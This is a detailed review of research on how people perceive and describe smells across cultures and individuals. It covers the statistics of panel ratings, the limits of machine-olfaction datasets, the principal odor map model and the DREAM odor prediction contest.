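| Source of variance | Rankings of ten odorants | Ratings of 15 smells | Ratings of 15 smells, levels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 41% | 14% | 17% |
| Group's overall level | Not measurable | 7% | Removed |
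| Person's overall level | Not measurable | 10% | Removed |
| Group-specific preferences | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Individual preferences and noise | 54% | 62% | 75% |

The two teams draw different conclusions, but they found group-specific preferences of about the same size. Their results differ much more in how much all groups had in common. The shared effect of the smell was about seven times as large as the group-specific effect in the rankings, but only twice as large in the ratings.

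The differences in average rating are harder to judge. The Hadza and the Yali used a three-point scale and the other groups a five-point scale. That alone doesn't explain the differences, since the Hadza gave the lowest ratings and the Yali gave some of the highest. But the Hadza gave much higher ratings in a newer study, *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2026), in which 394 people (Hadza, Dani from the New Guinea highlands, Pakistanis and Scots) rated 11 mostly food-related smells. The Hadza again used a three-point scale. Their lowest average for any smell was 48.5 out of 100, for fish, whereas their average over all smells in the earlier study was 29. The newer study included many children and used partly different smells, which may explain the change. Still, an average that shifts this much between two studies is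 weak evidence about a culture.

The order of the smells was more stable. Kowal and colleagues found a mean rank correlation of 0.79 between the four groups' average ratings. That is still lower than the 0.96 the formula above gives for groups of about 100 people, even if individuals correlate at only 0.2. Smells with nearly equal averages can easily swap ranks, which lowers the correlation somewhat, but the cultures probably do order some smells differently. The differences between cultures also varied significantly from smell to smell, which supports this.

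Cultures can rank a smell the same way but rate it very differently. Fish came last in all four cultures, but its average rating was 14 among Pakistanis and 48.5 among the Hadza. Few Hadza were neutral about fish, even though their average was near the middle of the scale. The standard deviation of their ratings was 48, close to the maximum possible. On a three-point scale, that means about 47 percent disliked the smell, 44 percent liked it and only 9 percent were unsure. Kowal and colleagues suggest that Hadza who live nearer to Lake Eyasi may eat more fish, though they did not record anyone's diet. If they are right, people within one culture disagree about fish for the same kind of reason that cultures do.

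Whether the level of liking matters depends on the decision. A soap maker choosing between two scents only needs to know how people rank them. To decide whether to add any scent at all, the soap maker also needs to know whether people like the higher-ranked one.

### Familiarity

Diet and surroundings could affect preferences by making some smells familiar. In the study by Sorokowski and colleagues, how familiar people said a smell was explained 37 percent of the variance in pleasantness, more than the smell and the population together. This analysis excludes the Yali, who did not rate familiarity. The Hadza knew fewer of the smells than the Poles did. After the researchers adjusted for familiarity, the Hadza's average pleasantness rating rose from 29 to 40, about the same as the Malaysians'.

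Much of this 37 percent comes from differences between people within the same culture. In the four remaining groups, the smell, the population and their combination explained 33 percent of the variance, and adding familiarity raised this to 51 percent. The additional 18 points must come from differences in familiarity between people of the same population who smelled the same thing.

Knowing a smell may also lead people to like it, but liking a smell may make them readier to say they know it. Someone who tends to answer yes will do so to both questions. Kowal and colleagues found a weaker link, with familiarity explaining 13.5 percent, but they did not check whether people could identify the smells they called familiar.

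Comparing children with adults might show whether people learn their preferences from their culture, since adults have had more time to learn. Kowal and colleagues expected ratings to vary less among younger people, but found about the same variability at all ages from 3 to 81. Age also explained less than 0.1 percent of the variance in pleasantness. Preferences could still be learned rather than innate if children learn them very early. Flavors from a mother's diet reach her child through amniotic fluid and breast milk. Agreement between cultures could also come from learning because, as Arshamian and colleagues note, people everywhere may share some of the relevant experiences.

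### What ten or fifteen smells can show

The percentages depend on which smells the researchers choose. Arshamian and colleagues picked ten odorants whose average ratings from New Yorkers were spread fairly evenly from very unpleasant to very pleasant. These averages varied more than those of 99.8 percent of random sets of ten from the same list. An odorant can have an extreme average only if most people agree about it, so this choice favored odorants that people agree on, at least in New York.

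People agree even more when the smells differ more widely. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, participants rated seven smells that ranged from feces to strawberry, and the average correlation between two people was 0.83. Now suppose the ten odorants in the ranking study had been more alike, so that the variance due to the odorant was halved and the cultural and individual variances stayed the same. The odorant's share would have fallen from 41 to about 25 percent, the individual share would have risen to 67 percent, and culture's share would have risen from 6 to 7 percent. The choice of odorants therefore affects the finding that 41 percent is universal more than the finding that culture matters much less than individual differences.

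The kind of smell matters too. The ten odorants were single molecules, whereas the best-known examples of cultural disagreement are foods, such as fermented herring in Sweden or durian in Southeast Asia. When Sorokowski and colleagues used smells of everyday things, the Yali liked onion far more than the other groups did, and the Tsimane' liked leather and disliked coffee, which Poles and Malaysians enjoyed. The Yali's preferences did not correlate significantly with those of any other group. But with 15 smells, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so the Yali may have agreed moderately with the others.

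A short list of smells can miss rare but strong differences. If one smell in 20 divided cultures sharply, a random list of ten would include no such smells 60 percent of the time, and a list of 15 would include none 46 percent of the time. But ten smells are enough to rule out each culture having its own unrelated set of preferences, because the first of the two shuffling controls shows what the data would look like if that were true.

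Some evidence also suggests that the agreement extends beyond the ten odorants. Arshamian and colleagues trained a model on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules, using a method that had done well in an odor prediction contest whose results were published in 2017. In every culture, the model's predictions matched the group's average ranking better than a randomly chosen member's ranking did. This is a weak test, because one person's ranking also reflects personal taste and noise, but a model trained on New Yorkers' ratings could not have passed it in every culture if pleasantness were mainly a matter of local custom.

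Even the small share of disagreement that is specific to groups may not be entirely cultural, because groups also differ in their genes, climate and air. In New York, Keller and colleagues found that Caucasian participants liked geranyl acetate more than Asian participants did, and either diet or receptor genes could explain the difference.

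## Do people mean the same thing by an odor word?

People often use the same odor word for different smells, even within one language. For example, the New Yorkers whose ratings Keller and Vosshall analyzed used "musky" for unpleasant body odors. The molecule they rated muskiest was isovaleric acid, which smells of sweaty socks and which experts do not describe as musky. Perfumers use the word for substances from animal glands and synthetic imitations of them, and also describe these as sweet, powdery and creamy.

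If a perfumer and one of these New Yorkers scored isovaleric acid for "musky", their disagreement would look just like one between two people with different receptors. A retest wouldn't separate the two cases, since people may give an odor the same wrong name every time they smell it, as *Is That "Mr." or "Ms." Lemon?* notes. In the sum from the first section, a private meaning is counted in the person-by-molecule effect, and one shared by a whole group in the culture-by-molecule effect.

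Tasks that don't use words can help separate the two kinds of disagreement. If the perfumer and the New Yorker both judge that isovaleric acid smells more like old cheese than like a musk perfume, they probably smell something similar and differ only in vocabulary.

### Odor words in other languages

English speakers usually describe a smell by naming a source, as in "like banana". For colors they have abstract words such as "red", which don't refer to any particular object. Jahai, a language spoken by hunter-gatherers in the rainforest of the Malay Peninsula, has about a dozen such words for smells. One, *cŋɛs*, describes the smell of petrol, smoke and bat droppings, and another describes the smell of blood, raw fish and raw meat.

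Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, asked ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age to name 80 color chips and 12 scratch-and-sniff odors, including cinnamon, gasoline and onion. They measured agreement about each item with Simpson's index:

agreement = sum of n(n − 1) over all the words used / N(N − 1)

Here N is the total number of answers and n is the number of times people gave a particular word. The index is the probability that two answers picked at random are the same word. If six of ten people say "musty", three say "smoky" and one says "sour", the index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.4.

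The Jahai agreed with each other about odors as much as about colors. The Americans agreed much less about odors than about colors. They also agreed less about odors than the Jahai did, even though only the Americans were familiar with the odors. Jahai answers for odors averaged five letters, and American answers averaged 66. One American, given cinnamon, said "sweet," then gum, then the brand name Big Red, while complaining of not being able to find the word.

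Some of the low agreement among the Americans comes from their choice of words, not from what they smelled. Other names for the cinnamon odor included "Red Hot", a cinnamon candy, and "spicy". The index counts these as complete disagreement, but all three people may have smelled much the same thing. This is the reverse of the "musky" problem, where one word stands for two smells.

Broad words also make agreement easier. If a language had only two smell words and people chose between them at random, they would still agree half the time. In *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018) gave 37 single molecules to 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch people. The Jahai used only 22 different answers, while the Dutch used 707. The Jahai again agreed more, and they answered in about 2 seconds, compared with 13 for the Dutch. They mostly used words for fragrant smells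 for molecules that smell of fruit, pine or roses, so their agreement wasn't just the result of having few words to choose from. But a Jahai answer may also convey less detail than a Dutch answer such as "house that isn't aired".

The researchers also filmed people's faces during the first two seconds. Four of the six facial movements they associated with unpleasant emotions, including wrinkling the nose, tended to appear for the same molecules in both groups, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.52. The two groups therefore seem to have disliked some of the same molecules, even though they described them very differently. Facial movements reveal little about whether a smell is more like fish or garlic, so the groups may still have perceived different qualities.

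### Are hunter-gatherers special?

In *Hunter-Gatherer Olfaction Is Special*, Majid and Kruspe (2018) tried to find out why the Jahai name odors so well by comparing two peoples who live in the same rainforest and speak related languages. The Semaq Beri traditionally hunt and gather, while the Semelai traditionally grew rice and collected forest products for trade. Eighteen Semaq Beri and 21 Semelai named 16 odors, such as leather, coffee and fish. The Semaq Beri agreed about odors as well as about colors, and 86 percent of their odor answers were abstract words. The Semelai agreed less about odors, and 56 percent of their answers named a source.

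Both languages have abstract smell words, so having the words isn't enough to produce agreement; people may also need to use them often. The Semaq Beri use theirs during any activity, but the Semelai have a taboo against using them in the forest. Majid and Kruspe describe other differences between the two peoples, such as their religious practices, so comparing these two communities can't show that hunting and gathering is the cause.

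A larger comparison has a similar weakness. In *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018) collected descriptions of colors, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells from 313 people who spoke or signed 20 languages. Two hunter-gatherers gave the same answer about a smell roughly three times in ten (average agreement 0.31), and two people from another community roughly one time in ten (0.10). But the sample included only one hunter-gatherer community, the Umpila of Australia, and agreement about smells was poor almost everywhere else.

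In a later review, *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology*, Majid (2021) calls it premature to conclude that smell vocabularies are more likely among hunter-gatherers. Researchers have also found such vocabularies among farmers and herders, and in languages with millions of speakers, such as Thai. Practice within one field can produce agreement too. Wine experts agree well about the smell of wine, but they describe the smell of coffee no better than other people do.

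### One list of words, used in different ways

Researchers can give everyone the same list of words to keep people from inventing their own, as the New York study did with 20 descriptors. But people still differ in how often they use the words. In that study, the median was about two descriptors per stimulus, and individuals ranged from about one for every two stimuli to nearly ten per stimulus.

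Three people never used "fish", the median person used it for 21 of the 1,000 stimuli, and one person used it for 505. The two people who used "fish" most were also the two who used the most descriptors overall. If the person with 505 was also the one who used the most descriptors, that person applied the average descriptor to 484 stimuli, so their count for "fish" was close to their average. Most of the gap between them and the median person would then come from response style rather than an unusual idea of what fish smells like or an unusual sense of smell. To find out whether someone has an unusual meaning for "fish", we need to look at *which* stimuli they call fishy, not how many.

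"Chemical" was the most common descriptor, and people applied it to anywhere from 80 to 798 stimuli. Familiarity helps explain why it was so common. About 70 percent of the time that people could smell something, they said they didn't know what it was. They used "chemical" more often than "edible" for these unknown smells, but used the two words equally often for smells they knew. "Chemical" therefore often seems to mean "I don't recognize this", which depends on what a person has smelled before as well as on the molecule.

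Keller and Vosshall suggest that people learn odor words by association and apply a word only when they can recall the smell that goes with it. Most people learn "garlic" from garlic, so they share a reference smell, but one person may learn "chemical" from bleach and another from paint or a school laboratory. The ratings fit this idea. "Garlic" had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of sulfur atoms in a molecule, whereas the strongest positive correlation between "chemical" and any molecular feature was 0.14. People describing smells in their own words also referred to products such as Vicks VapoRub and Marshmallow Fluff, which are not very useful references for someone who grew up where they aren't sold.

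### The same word in two datasets

Two panels that rate the same molecules agree only weakly about which ones fit an odor word, though they should agree if a word such as "garlic" has a shared reference smell. Rovai (2026), in *Comparability in the public olfactory record*, compared the New York ratings with Andrew Dravnieks's 1985 atlas of odor profiles, for which experts described molecules. The two sources have 65 molecules in common and 12 pairs of descriptors that share a word. Rovai correlated the ratings across the molecules for each pair, and the average correlation was 0.31.

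| Descriptor in both sources | Correlation across molecules |
|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.59 |
| Garlic | 0.27 |
| Musk / musky | 0.18 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 0.31 |

With 65 molecules, the correlation between two unrelated words would rarely exceed about 0.24, so the result for "garlic" is barely distinguishable from chance. Yet the two panels chose the same molecule, diethyl disulfide, as the best example of garlic among those they had both smelled. The correlation may be low because few molecules smell of garlic. If most of the 65 score close to zero, the correlation depends on a handful of molecules and on small, random differences among the rest. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement for a rare smell than for a common one.

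The result for "sweet" may also overstate how closely the two panels agree on what the word means. Rovai tested all 3,358 possible pairs of descriptors and found 29 with correlations too strong to attribute to chance. Of these, 24 included the New York panel's rating of pleasantness. The New Yorkers tended to call pleasant smells sweet, so the two panels may agree about "sweet" partly because they like the same molecules.

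The remaining disagreement may come from differences in concentration as well as in what the words mean. Experts and ordinary New Yorkers differ about "musky", and the meanings of other words may have drifted between 1985 and the 2010s. But the panels may also have smelled the molecules at different concentrations, which can change both the strength and the character of a smell. In the New York data, methyl salicylate was stronger than methyl caprylate when both were diluted to 1 part in 1,000, but weaker at 1 part in 100,000. Two panels that smelled these molecules at different dilutions could rank their strength in opposite orders, even if they had the same sense of smell and used words the same way.

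No one can rule this out from the records. The New York data give dilutions, but the public version of the atlas labels samples only "high" or "low", and nothing connects those words to a dilution. A script marks a sample as low if the word "low" appears in its name, not on the basis of a measurement. When Rovai matched the concentrations as closely as possible, only seven molecules remained, too few for a useful correlation. To settle the question, someone would have to give the same vials to both kinds of panel.

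Most datasets can't be compared even this closely. Rovai examined eight public datasets of how odors smell to people and found that 12 of the 28 pairs have no descriptor in common. An average pair shares only about 6 percent of its combined vocabulary. Treating different endings of the same word as a match didn't change the number of pairs with nothing in common, but Rovai didn't merge synonyms, so some of these datasets may describe the same qualities in different words.

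### When can we compare two groups' ratings?

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. Before they conclude that one country is happier than another, they need to know whether the questions work in the same way in both. Measurement invariance is the property of working in the same way, and it has three levels. Suppose that in each group

rating = a + b × strength of the quality the person perceives + noise

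The levels concern whether the quality, b and a are the same in both groups.

| Level | What must be the same | How it can fail for odors | What we can compare if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The quality that people rate | "Musky" means sweaty to one group and powdery to the other | Whether the same smells have more or less of the quality |
| Metric | Also b, the size of a step on the scale | The same increase in garlic smell adds 20 points in one group and 10 in the other | Differences between smells |
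| Scalar | Also a, the starting point | Two groups find a smell equally strong, but one rates every smell ten points higher | The groups' average ratings |

Scalar invariance must hold for the Hadza's lower average pleasantness ratings to show that they enjoyed the smells less than the Poles did. Metric invariance probably didn't hold between the native Israelis and Ethiopian immigrants in the essential oil study, since the Ethiopians favored the ends of the scale. Changing a, or changing b to another positive number, doesn't alter the order in which someone puts ten pens, so the ranking study in nine communities needed only configural invariance. This means that "pleasant" had to refer to the same quality in all nine.

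Researchers normally test the levels in order, using several questions about one quality. For sweetness, they might ask how well "sweet", "candy" and "vanilla" fit each smell. They fit one model in which each question's b can differ between the groups and another in which it must be the same. If the second model fits clearly worse, metric invariance fails. They then do the same for a. These tests can't detect a habit that raises a group's answers to all the questions together, because the same pattern would appear if the group really perceived more sweetness.

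A failure at the first level can also go unnoticed when researchers choose the words in advance. *Does aroma influence Indigenous and local people's selection and utilization of plants?*, a review of 29 publications, found that only 12 had studied local terms for smells and tastes. The others fitted people's answers into categories familiar from Western languages, such as "pleasant", "strong" and "bad". If local people divide smells differently, ratings on those categories can't reveal it.

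A physical reference could help with the strength of smells. Laboratories that measure odor pollution express their results as equivalent amounts of the standard chemical n-butanol. Rovai searched 53 public archives of smell data and found that none used n-butanol as a reference, although 26 included it among the odorants that people smelled. A shared reference would still have limits, because people's receptors may also respond differently to n-butanol.

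## What do machine olfaction datasets keep, and what do they throw away?

Machine olfaction is the attempt to give computers a sense of smell. Most models that predict how molecules smell learn from labels that no longer show who gave which answer. The most widely used training set lists odor words for about 5,000 molecules but doesn't identify the people who chose them. Some smaller datasets keep every answer, and some newer ones contain no human answers.

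### From a panel to a list of words

The Dravnieks atlas covers about 140 molecules and 146 descriptors. For each molecule and word, it gives the percentage of panelists who thought the word applied. These percentages show how much the panel disagreed about each word, but not which words the same panelist chose. If 50 percent chose "sweaty" for a molecule and 50 percent chose "floral", half the panel may have smelled sweat and the other half flowers, or half may have smelled both and the other half neither.

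GoodScents and Leffingwell, two databases from the flavor and fragrance trade, don't have percentages. *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023) merged them into one set of about 5,000 molecules and 138 descriptors, combining spelling variants and dropping descriptors that applied to 30 molecules or fewer. In the merged set, a word either applies to a molecule or doesn't. If "apple" is missing, the expert may have smelled no apple or may have thought that "fruity" covered it.

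Keller and Vosshall warn that trade descriptions follow no common standard and that their reliability is hard to determine. They also worry that most datasets favor molecules that are good examples of particular words. They quote two researchers who feared "a science of olfaction based on cinnamon and coffee".

The merged set doesn't record concentration either. *GraphNOSE* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of furaneol, which smells of strawberry when weak and caramel when strong. If one expert smelled it weak and another smelled it strong, the list would contain both words, just as it would if they had disagreed about the same sample. The paper's own model, one of the newest, still trains on these yes-or-no labels.

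Keller and Vosshall kept each person's answers. Their 55 participants each sniffed 1,000 stimuli and could smell something in 41,289 of the 55,000 cases. In each of those cases they answered 23 slider questions, for about 950,000 ratings in total. The cases where someone smelled nothing are also informative, because some may come from specific anosmias. An average over only the people who smelled something discards that information.

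Individual answers also include errors that averaging would remove. For example, a moderately pleasant smell may seem nicer after several foul ones. Keller and Vosshall gave each person the stimuli in a different random order, so these order effects roughly cancel in the panel's average but not in one person's ratings.

Pyrfume is a public archive of smell datasets. *Hierarchies of smell* (2026) reports that it contains more than 40 datasets and over 20,000 odorants, with descriptors in 14 of the datasets. Whether individual answers are kept depends on the original source and on what users do with the data. For example, *A comparative study of machine learning models on molecular fingerprints* (2025) merged ten of the sources into one table of 8,681 odorants and 200 descriptors. Merging provides more molecules to learn from, but a table with one list of words per molecule doesn't record each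 person's answers.

### Sensors instead of people

Two recent datasets avoid human disagreement by recording sensor readings. *SmellNet* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains readings from inexpensive gas sensors exposed to 50 nuts, spices, herbs, fruits and vegetables, each for six ten-minute sessions, and separate recordings of 43 mixtures. The label is the name of the substance, such as "cashew", so the assumption of one true label holds whatever anyone thinks of the smell. The paper's best model named the right substance 63 percent of the time. But these labels can't teach a model whether a person would find the smell pleasant, or even notice it.

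In a comparison with older datasets, the same paper lists 10,000 ratings for the molecules from the 2017 odor prediction contest. The contest used Keller and Vosshall's data, so this figure amounts to roughly one average per molecule and question and excludes nearly a million individual answers.

For *New York Smells*, Ozguroglu, Liang and colleagues (2025) carried an electronic nose with 32 sensors around parks, offices and dining halls, collecting 7,000 pairs of smell recordings and photographs from 3,500 objects. GPT-4o, an AI model, then labeled the objects and their materials from the photographs. The researchers checked 50 of the material labels and agreed with 84 percent of them. The most common mistake was confusing glass with whatever was behind it. These are ordinary errors, since a window is made of glass however it is labeled.

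| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels per item | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dravnieks atlas | Expert panel | A percentage for each of 146 words | Lost |
| GoodScents and Leffingwell | Flavor and fragrance trade | One list of words | Lost |
| Keller and Vosshall | 55 New Yorkers | Up to 55 people's ratings per stimulus | Kept |
| Bierling and colleagues | 1,227 people, mostly raised in Germany | Over 100 people's ratings on average | Kept |
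| Pyrfume archive | Many sources | Varies | Depends on the source |
| SmellNet, from Feng and colleagues | Researchers who knew the substance | One name | None collected |
| New York Smells, from Ozguroglu and colleagues | AI model looking at photographs | One object and one material | None collected |

### The six people who were too inconsistent

Even a dataset that keeps individual answers may leave out some individuals. Sixty-one people completed all ten visits of the New York study, but Keller and Vosshall analyzed only 55. They scored each person on the correlation between their first and second intensity ratings of the 40 repeated stimuli, and on the number of molecules they rated as stronger at the higher concentration. They then averaged each person's ranks on the two scores and excluded the lowest six people. They say that, by convention, they treat the bottom 10 percent as people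 who may be malingering or may have a poor sense of smell.

This rule has the advantage that neither score depends on agreement with other people, so someone who finds isovaleric acid floral every time can pass. But the rule can also remove answers that weren't careless.

A person with a poor sense of smell may report what they perceive accurately and still have low test-retest reliability. This reliability is the variance of the differences a person perceives between stimuli, divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Suppose two people's ratings both have a noise variance of 100. If the perceived differences have a variance of 300 for the first person and 100 for the second, their reliabilities are 300/400 = 0.75 and 100/200 = 0.5. The second person's reliability is lower only because they perceive smaller differences. Excluding people for low reliability therefore shifts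 the dataset toward those with a better sense of smell.

The rule also depends only on how consistently people rate intensity. In the German retest, pleasantness ratings were more consistent than intensity ratings, so someone who rates intensity erratically may still rate pleasantness reliably. Three of the 40 repeated stimuli, including the high concentration of 2-methyl-1-butanol, smelled substantially different to the panel the second time. If the contents of the vials had changed, a person who noticed would have looked inconsistent.

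Chance also affects the scores, since with 40 stimuli someone whose true reliability is 0.5 could easily get 0.4 or 0.6. A cutoff at the bottom 10 percent excludes people from any panel, however reliable its members are. Dropping six people out of 61 probably changes the averages little, but it matters more for measuring how widely people differ. Keller and Vosshall had also excluded some people earlier by not inviting them back after the first visit, which they describe only as a decision at their discretion.

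Lee and colleagues chose their test panel more strictly. They trained 26 candidates from the Philadelphia area and kept 18. Candidates needed a test-retest correlation above 0.35 and had to choose reasonable words for 20 common odorants, such as "mint" for one form of carvone. Unlike the New York rule, this second requirement can exclude someone whose perception is consistent but unusual.

In training, every panelist learned each word from the same reference smell. "Apple" was a green apple Jolly Rancher candy, and "medicinal" was Vicks VapoRub. This should reduce disagreement about what the words mean, but it also makes the panel less like the public and ties its vocabulary to American products.

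### The principal odor map

Lee and colleagues used this panel to test a graph neural network, a model that takes a network of points and links as input, in this case atoms and chemical bonds. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that describes properties such as its element, charge and number of attached hydrogen atoms. In each round, the model updates every atom's list using the lists of its neighbors. After several rounds, an atom's list reflects its wider surroundings, for example that it is an oxygen atom next to a ring.

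The model then adds up all the atoms' lists and passes the total through more layers, which produce 256 numbers for the whole molecule. These are the molecule's coordinates on what Lee and colleagues call the principal odor map. A final layer converts them into 138 scores between 0 and 1, one per descriptor. Training pushes a score toward 1 if the trade databases list that word for the molecule and toward 0 otherwise. Molecules with similar descriptions therefore tend to be close together on the map, even if their structures differ.

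In tests on molecules held out from training, when one molecule had a label and another didn't, the model gave the first a higher score for that label about 89 percent of the time. The score is closer to an estimate of whether a trade database would list the word than of how many people would smell it. A score of 0.7 for "fruity" doesn't mean that 70 percent of people would smell fruit, because the training data didn't include how many people did.

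In a harder test, at least 15 panelists smelled each of 400 new molecules twice, picked the words that applied from a list of 55, and scored each chosen word from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues dropped 77 molecules, mostly because the smell was too weak or the sample was contaminated.

Contamination can make a label wrong even when panelists agree. Panelists called one sample buttery because it was contaminated with diacetyl, a compound well known for its buttery smell. Averaging ratings from more panelists or asking for a second sniff wouldn't have revealed the problem, because everyone was smelling the same diacetyl.

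For each of the remaining 323 molecules, Lee and colleagues correlated the panel's average ratings on the 55 words with the model's scores and with each panelist's own ratings. Although the panelists had smelled the molecules and the model had only their structures, the model came closer to the average than the median panelist did for 53 percent of the molecules. An older type of model trained on the same labels did so for 41 percent. The result shows that trade labels, despite their faults, contain much information about how an average panel will describe a new molecule.

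### What "better than the median panelist" means

The panel's average is an unusual target for comparing a model with people, because a panelist who perceives a molecule differently from the others will score badly even with an accurate description. In the invented example below, half the panel smells only sweat and the other half only flowers.

| | Sweaty | Floral | Garlic | Vanilla | Correlation with the panel average |
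|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each panelist in one half | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Each panelist in the other half | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Model that predicts the average exactly | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model that wrongly adds some garlic | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Both models score higher than every panelist, but neither describes what any panelist smelled. Even the first model would score only 0.58 at predicting one particular panelist's rating. If that panelist's perception was stable, their own earlier rating would predict the new rating much better.

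Noise also puts the panelists at a disadvantage to the model. The average ratings of about 15 panelists correlated at 0.80 between the first and second sniffs. If the stable part of the average has variance V, the noise in the average has variance V/4, since V/(V + V/4) = 0.8. One person's noise is 15 times as large, or 3.75V, and averaging two sniffs halves it to about 1.9V. Even if a panelist's perception matched the average perfectly, their ratings would therefore correlate with the panel average at only about 0.6. This estimate is rough because the 0.80 pools all the molecules and words. The model doesn't have this noise, so it can beat many panelists without being especially accurate.

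Neuroscience News' *AI Cracks the Code on Odor Perception* overstated the result by reporting that the model predicted the average better than any single panelist. That would require the model to beat the panelist who came closest to the average, but the 53 percent refers to the median panelist.

Lee and colleagues say that they designed the model to predict the population average and that it does not yet account for individual differences. It gives a molecule the same scores no matter who smells it, so beating the median panelist is not evidence that it can predict any one person's ratings. The panel's data could be used to test this by comparing the model's scores with each panelist's ratings. But Lee and colleagues had to withhold about 45 percent of the chemical structures under a commercial agreement, which makes it harder for others to test new models on the same data.

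### How well could a model predict the average?

*A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, August 2026) describes a contest that tried to measure how much room for improvement is left. Twenty-six teams predicted how different two mixtures of molecules smell, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1. They had 507 measurements of mixture pairs for training, and the final test used 46 hidden pairs.

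To measure the hidden pairs, the organizers had 34 people repeatedly sniff three vials and pick the odd one out. This avoids disagreement about odor words because nobody has to describe anything. The organizers collected about 140 answers per pair, roughly four per person, and pooled them. Four answers reveal little about one person, since someone who guesses every time will get at least two right about 41 percent of the time.

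The organizers averaged the predictions of six leading teams, and this ensemble correlated at 0.57 with the measured distances. A version that used only predicted odor words for the ingredients reached 0.61. Many of those words came from versions of the principal odor map, so this result also depends on trade labels.

With only 46 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.57 runs from about 0.34 to 0.74, so the two versions may be equally good. The organizers also chose the six teams after seeing their test results, which may make the ensemble look better than it is. On 50 new pairs, which 16 other people rated for similarity, the correlation was about 0.47 for the ensemble and 0.54 for the version based on words.

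Whether 0.57 is good depends on the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given how inconsistent the labels are. Satarifard and colleagues used two reliability limits. The within-subject limit compares the first half of people's trials with the second half. The across-subject limit compares one half of the people with the other half. Let S be the variance of the differences between pairs that everyone perceives, P the variance of lasting personal differences, and N the noise variance of a single trial. For n people with k trials each, the expected correlations are

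within subjects = (S + P/n) / (S + P/n + 2N/(nk))

across subjects = S / (S + 2P/n + 2N/(nk))

Personal differences raise the within-subject correlation, because the same people are on both sides of the comparison. They lower the across-subject correlation, just as noise does. The across-subject limit is the right standard for a model of people in general, and the within-subject limit is the right one for a model of these 34 people.

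In their discussion, Satarifard and colleagues give a split-half reliability of 0.69 for the hidden pairs but don't specify which of the two limits it is. Either way, a perfect model could score higher than 0.69, because that figure is the correlation between two noisy halves of the data, whereas the contest compared models with the less noisy average of all the data. If the two halves correlate at 0.69, the formula for group averages in the section on culture gives the full average a reliability of 2 × 0.69/1.69 = 0.82. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so it would correlate with that average at the square root of 0.82, or about 0.90. The gap between the ensemble and a perfect model is therefore closer to 0.33 than to 0.12, the difference between the ensemble's score and 0.69.

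## Can a model predict what one person will smell?

Models can predict better than chance how a person will rate a new molecule, but most of their accuracy comes from what that person's ratings have in common with everyone else's. The main evidence comes from the DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge, a public contest that Keller, Gerkin and colleagues (2017) describe in *Predicting human olfactory perception from chemical features of odor molecules*.

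### The 2017 contest

The organizers used the ratings that Keller and Vosshall had collected in New York, but only those from the 49 people who agreed to have their data shared. They had rated 476 molecules on 21 attributes: intensity, pleasantness and 19 descriptors. The organizers also supplied 4,884 chemical features of each molecule, such as which atoms it contains and how they connect.

Twenty-two teams received the ratings of 338 molecules to train their models. The organizers used another 69 molecules to rank the teams publicly during the contest, and released those ratings near the end. They kept the ratings of the last 69 hidden for the final test, so no team could do well by memorizing answers.

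Teams had to predict each person's ratings of the hidden molecules and, in a separate task, the mean and standard deviation of the 49 people's ratings. The standard deviation measures how much people differ about a molecule, but not who differs from whom. It also depends partly on the mean. If the average rating for "fish" is close to 0, nearly everyone must have answered 0, so the spread is small too.

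Cokelaer, Bansal and colleagues (2016) explain the scoring in *DREAMTools*. For the individual task, the organizers correlated each person's actual ratings with the predicted ones across the 69 hidden molecules, then averaged the 49 correlations. A correlation doesn't change if all of someone's ratings run ten points high, so teams gained nothing by learning that part of a person's response style.

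| Best correlation with actual ratings | Individuals | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Pleasantness | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Descriptors (average of 19) | 0.21 | 0.55 |

In both tasks, "garlic", "sweet", "fruit", "spices" and "burnt" were among the easiest attributes to predict, and "chemical", "musky", "warm" and "wood" were among the hardest. "Chemical" and "musky" may be hard to predict because people use each word for very different smells.

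Some people seemed much easier to predict than others. For 16 of the 21 attributes, the best-predicted person had a correlation above 0.5, but much of this is luck. With 69 molecules, a measured correlation is typically off by about 0.12, and the luckiest of 49 people will score around 0.26 above their true correlation. So even if a descriptor were equally predictable for everyone, with a true correlation of 0.21, we would expect the best score to be almost 0.5. People who used only a narrow range of the descriptor sliders were harder to predict, perhaps because their scores depended on the few molecules they applied any descriptor to.

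The organizers also compared the whole panel's predicted and actual profiles for each molecule. For 44 of the 69 hidden molecules, the correlation across the 21 attributes exceeded 0.9. A model that predicted the same typical profile every time would also score well, because most molecules get middling averages for intensity and pleasantness and low averages for most descriptors. In a stricter test, the organizers checked whether each predicted profile was closer to its own molecule's actual profile than to any of the other 68. This was true for 14 molecules, whereas guessing would get about one right.

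### Why the average is easier to predict

All three correlations are lower for individuals than for the population. This doesn't show that individuals are unpredictable, because a single rating contains much more noise than an average of 49 ratings, and no model can predict noise.

Suppose the part of a molecule's effect that everyone shares has a variance of 1, lasting personal differences also have a variance of 1, and the noise in one rating has a variance of 4. A model that knew exactly how each molecule smells to each person would correlate with that person's ratings at √(2/6) = 0.58. A model that knew exactly how the panel responds on average would correlate with the panel's average ratings at 0.96, because averaging leaves only 1/49 of the noise variance. The gap between these two perfect models is larger than the gap between any pair of scores in the table.

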